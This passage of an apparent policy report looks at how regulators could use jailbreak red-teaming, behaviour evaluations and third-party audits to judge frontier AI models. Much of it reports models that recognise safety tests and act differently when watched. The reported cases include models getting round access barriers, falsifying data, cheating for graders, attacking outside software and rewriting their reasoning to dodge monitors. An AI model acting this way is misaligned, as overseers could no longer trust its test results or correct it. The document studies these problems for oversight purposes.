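| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

The expert's attacks were 12 times as likely to succeed as random ones against Grok 4.5, and 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test that finds no failures would therefore be much weaker evidence if the testers were unskilled than if they were experts. For the two models with no failures, Timm and colleagues estimate the minimum an attacker using their methods and software would probably have to spend. A regulator can use that estimate more easily than a bare statement that the testers found nothing.

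Even so, the two tests with clean results could have missed many successful attacks. Finding no successes in 1,000 random attempts is consistent with about 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations working. The automated graders also missed 23.6% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked. If they missed answers at that rate for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, including the automated method that AISI had introduced in February.

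Different teams can get different results when they test the same model. None of the four companies that tested GPT-6 Astra found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then took steps to block these jailbreaks. The internal team had more access and may have counted less serious failures. OpenAI does not say how many hours each company worked or how many attacks it tried. A regulator would need those numbers before treating the four companies' results as support for approval.

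### How serious a failure has to be

Because every system may have some jailbreak, a regulator also has to decide which failures should block a release. The US government faced that decision three days after Fable 5 came out. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify some software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June 2026 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users.

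Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. In tests, it found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Government researchers tested the safeguards, and the controls ended on 30 June. If Anthropic's account is right, the suspension was close to a false refusal. The thousands of hours of testing before release could not have settled the matter, because the main result concerned universal jailbreaks and the government acted on a narrow one.

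Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels, from 0 (no concern) to 4 (critical). Assessors consider how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. They can raise the resulting level if it seems too low, but cannot lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores, so Amazon's finding would probably have scored 0.

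Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to decide what to repair first. It is riskier as a rule for approval, because the standard falls whenever a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker blocked on one model can move to another. A regulator that judged each release only by what it added to existing tools could approve a series of poorly protected models.

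### From improvised tests to shared methods

In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming of generative AI and found little agreement on how to do it. Exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, the testers' resources and what developers did with the results. The researchers warned that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

Some shared methods now exist. AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025. That May, it published a worked example of how to use such tests to argue that a model is protected against misuse. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the software industry's rules for reporting flaws could apply to AI safeguards.

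Developers also offer outsiders rewards, called bug bounties, for finding jailbreaks. Fable 5 went through a bug bounty before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. An unclaimed reward suggests that finding a jailbreak takes more effort than the reward is worth, but only if skilled people tried to claim it and would rather report a flaw than use or sell it.

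FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, proposed by Timm and colleagues, is the closest of these to a test that a regulator could adopt. It requires a model to resist widely available attacks that other developers already know how to stop. They stress that a model can meet the standard without being secure. A regulator could use it as a cheap first test, rejecting applicants that fail before paying experts for a longer search for vulnerabilities.

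Developers still make many of the decisions about testing. The severity scale is a draft that covers only cyber misuse, and no common rule sets how many teams must test a model, for how long or with what access.

### The bank stress-test analogy

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a recession or a market crash. The tests run before 2008 didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices, so a bank could pass and still be unprepared for the fall that came.

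Red teams can make the same mistake by giving the imagined attacker too little time or money. A regulator can correct this fairly easily by requiring a bigger budget. For one of its tests, OpenAI already plots the model's success rate against the number of attempts, n, and counts the model as successful only if it resists all n. Leaving out a type of attack is harder to correct, since more hours spent on familiar attacks may never reveal an unfamiliar one. Automated searches help a little by trying combinations nobody has thought of, but they start from methods people have chosen.

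Red-teaming is better evidence than a bank stress test in one respect, because a successful attack on the actual product is an observed failure, while a bank's projected loss comes from a model of the economy. In other respects, AI developers are in a worse position than banks. Attackers look for a model's weakest safeguard and reuse whatever works, while a fall in house prices is not aimed at a bank's weakest loans. A bank can also hold more capital, which absorbs losses from any cause, but a repaired safeguard may stop only the attack that the testers found.

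What Anthropic calls a safety margin is the nearest thing to a capital reserve. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attack that gets slightly past them may still not reach anything dangerous. Monitoring adds some protection against attacks that nobody predicted, if it catches them quickly enough.

### What a mature method would report

Suppose six teams each spend up to 300 hours attacking a model, without sharing their findings. Four find a universal jailbreak, the fastest after 40 hours and the slowest after 250. A regulator would learn much more from these results than from one team's. The fastest time matters most if attackers are likely to share what they find, while the spread shows how much the result depends on who does the testing. The analysis should include the two teams that found nothing, because leaving out their 600 hours would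 make the model look easier to break than it was.

The report would also show how the red-teamers' hours covered the threat model. OpenAI's cyber threat model includes attacks on critical infrastructure and the financial system, and users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. Red-teamers who worked only in single conversations would not test that last route, however many hours they spent. For each route, the report would list the attacks tried, the testers' tools and access, and the effort spent.

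After the developer repairs the failures, the original teams would try variations on their attacks and a new team would start from scratch. A configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's repair of the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, so the only independent result was for the version that had failed. Improvement in one field can also hide weakness in others. Timm and colleagues' expert attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

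Testers would also repeat the checks on harmless requests, because a developer can make a model harder to jailbreak by having it refuse more of everything. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

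## Testing models that can tell they are being tested

Behaviour evaluations test whether a model causes harm while doing an honest user's job, for instance by breaking into a system to finish a task sooner. Safeguards against misuse do little to prevent this kind of harm. When testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces where a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, blocked their task. A model failed if it looked for a way round the barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 64% of the runs and Astra failed 19%. OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

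A regulator would treat test runs as a sample of how the model will behave in use, which is sound only if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. It recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. It will then break the rule in 0.1% of tests but 1.9% of real tasks, 19 times as often. Running more tests would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in real use.

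A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the model can tell it is being tested. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 runs without a violation would normally put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000. If the model recognized all but 500 of those runs as tests, the results show only that its failure rate in real work is below about 6 in 1,000.

Actual models resemble this one only if three claims hold, each of which needs its own evidence: models can recognise tests, they sometimes say so, and recognising a test changes what they do.

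### Recognising a test

According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Needham and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models can tell tests from real use better than chance. More recent models do far better than chance on some common tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also used a monitoring program to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

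| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The model mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The first column measures what GPT-5.2 can work out when asked. It does not show that the model considered the question while working.

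Models from other developers can also tell they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the evaluator Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six openly available models for a distinction between evaluation and real use. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, one describing the other party as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator, and used the average difference to sort real conversations from benchmark questions. Given one of each, the measure ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure may partly reflect differences in style and subject between the conversations and the benchmark questions.

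### Saying so

Models increasingly mention in their answers or written reasoning that they may be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did so about 13% of the time in Anthropic's automated audits, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage, tested GPT-6 Astra over three days. Astra expressed awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the rate was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. OpenAI reports that Apollo concluded Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for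 or against its alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of awareness.

Training for ability alone can lead a model to mention that it might be in a test. OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) examined the company's o3 model at successive points in training, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which it did so rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The researchers suggest that reasoning about what earns a reward is useful in many kinds of training, so training may keep reinforcing it.

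Counting the answers in which a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum estimate of how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without saying so. Heidari and colleagues found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, even though all six models distinguished tests internally. The prompts that scored as most test-like on the internal measure were mostly not the ones that led models to mention testing.

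A model may mention being tested less often and still be just as aware of it. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, its written reasoning mentioned grading and oversight in 54.9% of runs before safety training and 2.7% in the released model, while its rate of misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had stopped writing that reasoning down.

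### Acting on it

According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the model's awareness of being tested but keep the task the same.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to avoid "covert actions", such as lying or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that greater awareness of testing may have confounded the result. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed mentions of testing from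 the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement therefore probably occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

In an outside experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of the newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

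Awareness can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in the workplace-barrier test and in similar situations in real programming work. All six respected barriers less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Compliance depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that guessed correctly respected the barrier 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. The researchers note that the test cases matched the real ones only approximately.

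Anthropic produced a more extreme case by deliberately training a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but would help if it was told in the prompt that someone would grade its answer and the grader was plainly visible.

In other studies, recognizing a test made little difference. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites two of them. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found that only five of 25 models changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1%, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that voiced awareness had a limited effect. But the contrast between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that a regulator should not assume such findings will hold for the next model.

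A model's awareness that it may be in a test also makes its failures harder to interpret. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they excluded it more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how far that influenced it. If Astra attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as fake, these runs are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it. A regulator should therefore not excuse a failure because the model described the environment as simulated.

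### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to remove the cues that let a model recognise a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company and gives them realistic infrastructure. OpenAI has built tests from real incidents involving its models, and in July 2026 it reported that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is better evidence that the tests are valid than a realistic appearance would be, because OpenAI compared them with the behaviour they were meant to predict.

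Making tests more realistic works only if testers can find the cues that a model uses to tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment may seem real to one generation of models and obviously artificial to the next. A regulator who sees a low rate of voiced suspicion could then wrongly conclude that the test was convincing, when the model had suspected a test and not said so.

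Williams and colleagues test models on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. Their method, deployment simulation, takes a conversation with an earlier model, removes that model's last reply and has the new model write one instead. Graders then count how often the new replies involve any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user. The counts serve as forecasts of the new model's behaviour after release, when the developer can check them. GPT-5.2 was asked to classify the simulated conversations and labelled 5.12% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

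The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Tests made of deliberately difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13. However, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers mainly blame differences between the simulated and real environments, which they say better engineering could reduce.

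Deployment simulation assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, but they may find new uses for a more capable model. It also misses most rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

Outside testers also lack the best data, which developers hold. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. A regulator could reduce that gap by requiring developers to give outside testers access to suitable records.

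Simulation is harder when a model uses tools, since an unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems. Another model therefore simulates the tools' responses, using saved code and records of the original work. An AI judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time with all these aids, and 11.6% of the time without them. The expected rate would be 50% if the two versions were indistinguishable.

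OpenAI used this method on 54,218 programming tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. Among the tasks in which neither Astra nor Sol voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations. This supports OpenAI's view that Astra behaves better than Sol, though the check could not exclude tasks that a model recognised as tests without saying so.

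### Reading the reasoning and altering the internals

A model's written reasoning can reveal why it behaved well. If it respects a barrier because it suspects a grader is watching, the regulator should give that run little weight. OpenAI counts such cases as "oversight gaming", but its monitor infers the motive from the text and cannot establish that the suspicion caused the behaviour. Adding or removing mentions of testing, as OpenAI and Apollo did in 2025, gives better evidence of whether it did.

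Both methods rely on the assumption that the reasoning that matters appears in the text, but this assumption is getting weaker. In one set of tests, Astra changed its written reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI notes that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes mostly from tests in which it was instructed to do so. As the assumption weakens, it also becomes harder to catch a model that deliberately underperforms on capability tests.

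Penalising a model for saying it suspects a test could make matters worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning, or against internal measures of it, may teach the model to avoid detection instead of changing how it makes decisions.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity as well as its text. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic identified and suppressed internal patterns associated with suspicious or artificial situations. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing tests explained only part of its improvement. This kind of result is useful to a regulator because it estimates how much of a good score depends on the model's awareness of being tested.

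The experiment assumes that the suppressed patterns represent test awareness and little else. If they also represent general suspicion, suppressing them might make the model more gullible and exaggerate the effect of testing. Incomplete suppression can make the effect look too small. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to print a marker when it treats a situation as a test. Telling the model it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, while altering its internal activity had a weaker effect. Strong alterations can also damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that one of their alterations produced empty answers at some settings.

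In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much, which a regulator would need to know to correct the model's score.

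### Whether the problem can be corrected

Critics argue that behaviour tests lose value as models improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, argues that similar scores from one model to the next may indicate a decline in safety, because newer models are better at recognising the tests. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model because the model so often voiced awareness of being tested. Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

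Others think that developers can measure the effect and allow for it. The goal, which cheema calls "evaluation invariance", is for a model to behave consistently whether or not it believes it is being tested. Such a model could recognise every test without making the results misleading. OpenAI points out that models with better scores on the workplace-barrier test tended to behave better in real use, even though the test understated how well they all behaved. The scores were therefore useful for comparing models, but not for predicting how often each would misbehave.

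The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can check the correction. For common faults, such as overstating what a task achieved, developers can compare forecasts with real use and adjust the forecasts. A model that was waiting for a rare opportunity to do serious damage might produce no errors to learn from until it was too late. The critics have the stronger case there, since a correction that works for ordinary carelessness may fail for deliberate deception. In that case, passing a behaviour test should count for little towards approval, though a serious failure could still justify refusal.

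### What would let a regulator rely on a behaviour test

For common faults, the regulator could first set a limit, say one violation per 1,000 tasks. The developer would then run the same 10,000 realistic tasks twice, once unchanged and once with a statement that they are a test. If the model broke a rule three times in the unchanged version, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 0.9 per 1,000, just under the limit. A similar result in the labelled version would suggest that recognising the test made little difference, unless the model had already recognised the unchanged tasks as a test.

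To allow for that possibility, the regulator could count only the runs that the model mistook for real work and assume that all three violations happened in those runs. If the model mistook half the runs for real work, the range would extend to about 1.8 per 1,000, and the developer would need more or better tests.

This calculation depends on knowing how many tests the model recognised, so the method for measuring recognition must also be tested. Researchers could train some models to behave differently when they detect a test and others to behave consistently, then ask evaluators to tell them apart. The regulator would rely on the method only if it caught nearly all the inconsistent models, including those that don't say they have recognised a test, and rarely flagged the consistent ones. Developers would also need to show that their forecasts had matched how models behaved in real use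 across several releases, and to repeat the recognition checks for each new generation of models.

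## Third-party audits and testing standards

Developers run most tests of frontier models themselves, keep the records, and profit if a regulator accepts the results. Today, a regulator would usually have to take a developer's word for how many times the company had repeated an evaluation. Car and aircraft regulators have relied on manufacturers in similar ways, sometimes with disastrous consequences.

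### Volkswagen and Boeing

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. The official test put a car on rollers in a laboratory and ran it through a fixed driving pattern. Volkswagen's software tracked steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time, and switched the pollution controls fully on only when these matched the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

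Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the cheating only when regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators' veto therefore helped to expose a fraud that the official test had missed. Repeating that test in an independent laboratory would have produced the same wrong result, and an auditor who reruns a developer's evaluation on a model that recognises tests has the same problem.

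When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it lacked information that Boeing had. The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In 2020, investigators for a US House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

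Rerunning the tests Boeing submitted would not have helped, because Boeing had not submitted the most important result. An auditor therefore has to check what a company submits and also look for evidence it left out.

### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send queries and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers company materials such as training data, code and internal test results.

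| Access | What auditors can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | That the model can do, or fail to do, something they have seen | Whether worse failures exist, and what causes the ones they found |
| Model internals | How the model holds up against stronger attacks and after further training | What the developer trained it on, and which results it left out |
| Company records | Which tests the developer ran, and whether the questions were in the training data | Whether the records are complete |

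An auditor with only black-box access has to guess which prompts might defeat a model's refusals. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt alters the probability of a harmful answer, and keep making the changes that raise it. If this search finds nothing, that is better evidence of safety than if guesswork does. The auditor can also use the weights to train the model further, which can reveal hidden abilities.

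Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, and they may have differed in skill, but the result is what Casper and colleagues would predict.

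Developers worry that auditors with this much access could leak a model or reveal how it works. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, or send their programs to the developer's computers and get back only the results. The second arrangement protects the weights, but auditors must trust that the developer ran the programs on the right model.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that express how much confidence an audit deserves. At Level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, they see more confidential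 information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends Level 1 for frontier developers in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at Level 4. The Decoder reports that the proposal calls this level "treaty-grade". Brundage and colleagues say that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet. A regulator relying on audits today would have to accept some risk of a fraud like Volkswagen's. It could reduce that risk with heavy penalties for false statements and protection for employees who report them.

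When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made its staff more confident that their measurements were not misleading. The answers are useful evidence if they are true, and METR could not have obtained the same assurance by querying the model.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

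The most extensive published audit of a frontier developer's records concerns how fast AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of what they saw, including scores for unreleased models, measures of training and computing, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

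METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with an earlier model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included models not yet released. Nobody with access only to public models could have calculated the higher figure.

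Access also allowed METR to judge how good the evidence was. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had given them with little thought and one person's speed does not determine the company's. METR's view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so an auditor who had stopped earlier might have reached a different conclusion.

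In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also compared the public report with a private version and other confidential data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The doubling that METR estimated is for October and concerns models' scores, so it does not by itself contradict Anthropic's August statement about the speed of its research.

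METR (2026) had found different faults in Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Twice in one year, outside reviewers with confidential access found important weaknesses in a case Anthropic had published. Anthropic had invited both reviews.

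Readers of the November assessment cannot check it. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose only what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

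McCandlish's argument is a stronger reason to keep evidence from competitors than from a regulator. The FDA reads drug companies' trade secrets and must by law protect them. An AI regulator with the same duty could receive the full report and publish a summary of its reasons. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but the regulator would have the power to demand the rest of the data.

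In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, so that METR could assess the risk that AI agents would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

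### Access that others can withdraw

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control. OpenAI made a similar promise days later. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

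Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers do narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

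An approval regime could not work if any tier let the applicant decide whether the regulator sees a bad result. The applicant would also have to supply complete data, which voluntary arrangements do not guarantee. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The investigators praised the access they eventually had and stood by their findings.

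Governments can also interrupt access to models. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute before release, then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A country whose approval decisions depended on early access to foreign models would have to secure that access by law or treaty. It could bar an untested model from its own market, but the developer might launch elsewhere first.

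Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had made public, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

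The researchers dispute this. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni, who wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They feared that how OpenAI spoke about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

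Public statements do not establish which account is right, but either way, an employee might reasonably be unsure what is safe to tell an auditor. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A regulator could go further by defining in advance which disclosures to auditors are lawful. This would also protect a company against employees who leak its secrets.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

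The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

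Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulate pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The same audit firms reported more accurately under the new system than under the usual one, so they had already been able to measure pollution correctly. Plants under the new system also cut their emissions.

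The trial changed how auditors were paid, assigned and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The auditors also measured a quantity that a second visitor could measure again with the same instruments, which is rarely possible with AI risks. Still, the trial gives regulators good reason to distrust any system in which developers pick their auditors. Illinois' new law forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, but it still lets the developer choose the auditor.

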